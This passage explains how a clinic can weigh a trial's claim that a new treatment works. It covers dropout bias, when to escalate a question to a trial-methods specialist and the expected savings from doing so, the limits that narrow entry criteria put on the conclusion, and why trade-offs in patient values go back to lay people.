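The report counted only patients who finished. A third of those on the new treatment left, compared with 7% of those on the standard one. If none of the patients who left improved, the standard treatment did better. The specialist would want to know why they left and how the result changes under other assumptions. For example, if 20 of the 100 who left the new treatment improved and none of the 20 who left the standard treatment did, the two treatments would have done equally well. If many left because the new treatment was making them worse, the trial gives the clinic no good reason to prefer the new treatment.

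A "no" to question 3 would therefore overturn the whole claim, even though the lay judge answered the first two questions correctly. It would also undermine a favourable answer to question 4. Chance would not easily produce a ten-point gap among the patients who finished, but a statistical test can't correct for patients who left for reasons related to the treatment. The clinic should settle question 3 before it pays a statistician to answer question 4.

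The escalation rule also supports paying the specialist in trial methods. If a lay judge would get question 3 wrong 40% of the time and the specialist 10%, and adopting a poor treatment would cost $50,000, the expected saving is $15,000. The clinic should escalate this question for every trial, because a lay judge who has just matched all the figures may be too confident to ask for help.

A "no" to question 5 would limit the conclusion without overturning it. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) cites research showing that entry criteria exclude 86% of depressed outpatients from antidepressant trials. If this trial excluded people with a second illness, it could be sound and still reveal little about the clinic's typical patient.

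Question 6 goes back to lay people because it concerns what the patients value. A psychiatrist can tell them how often the treatment causes insomnia, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a better chance of recovery is worth several weeks of bad sleep.
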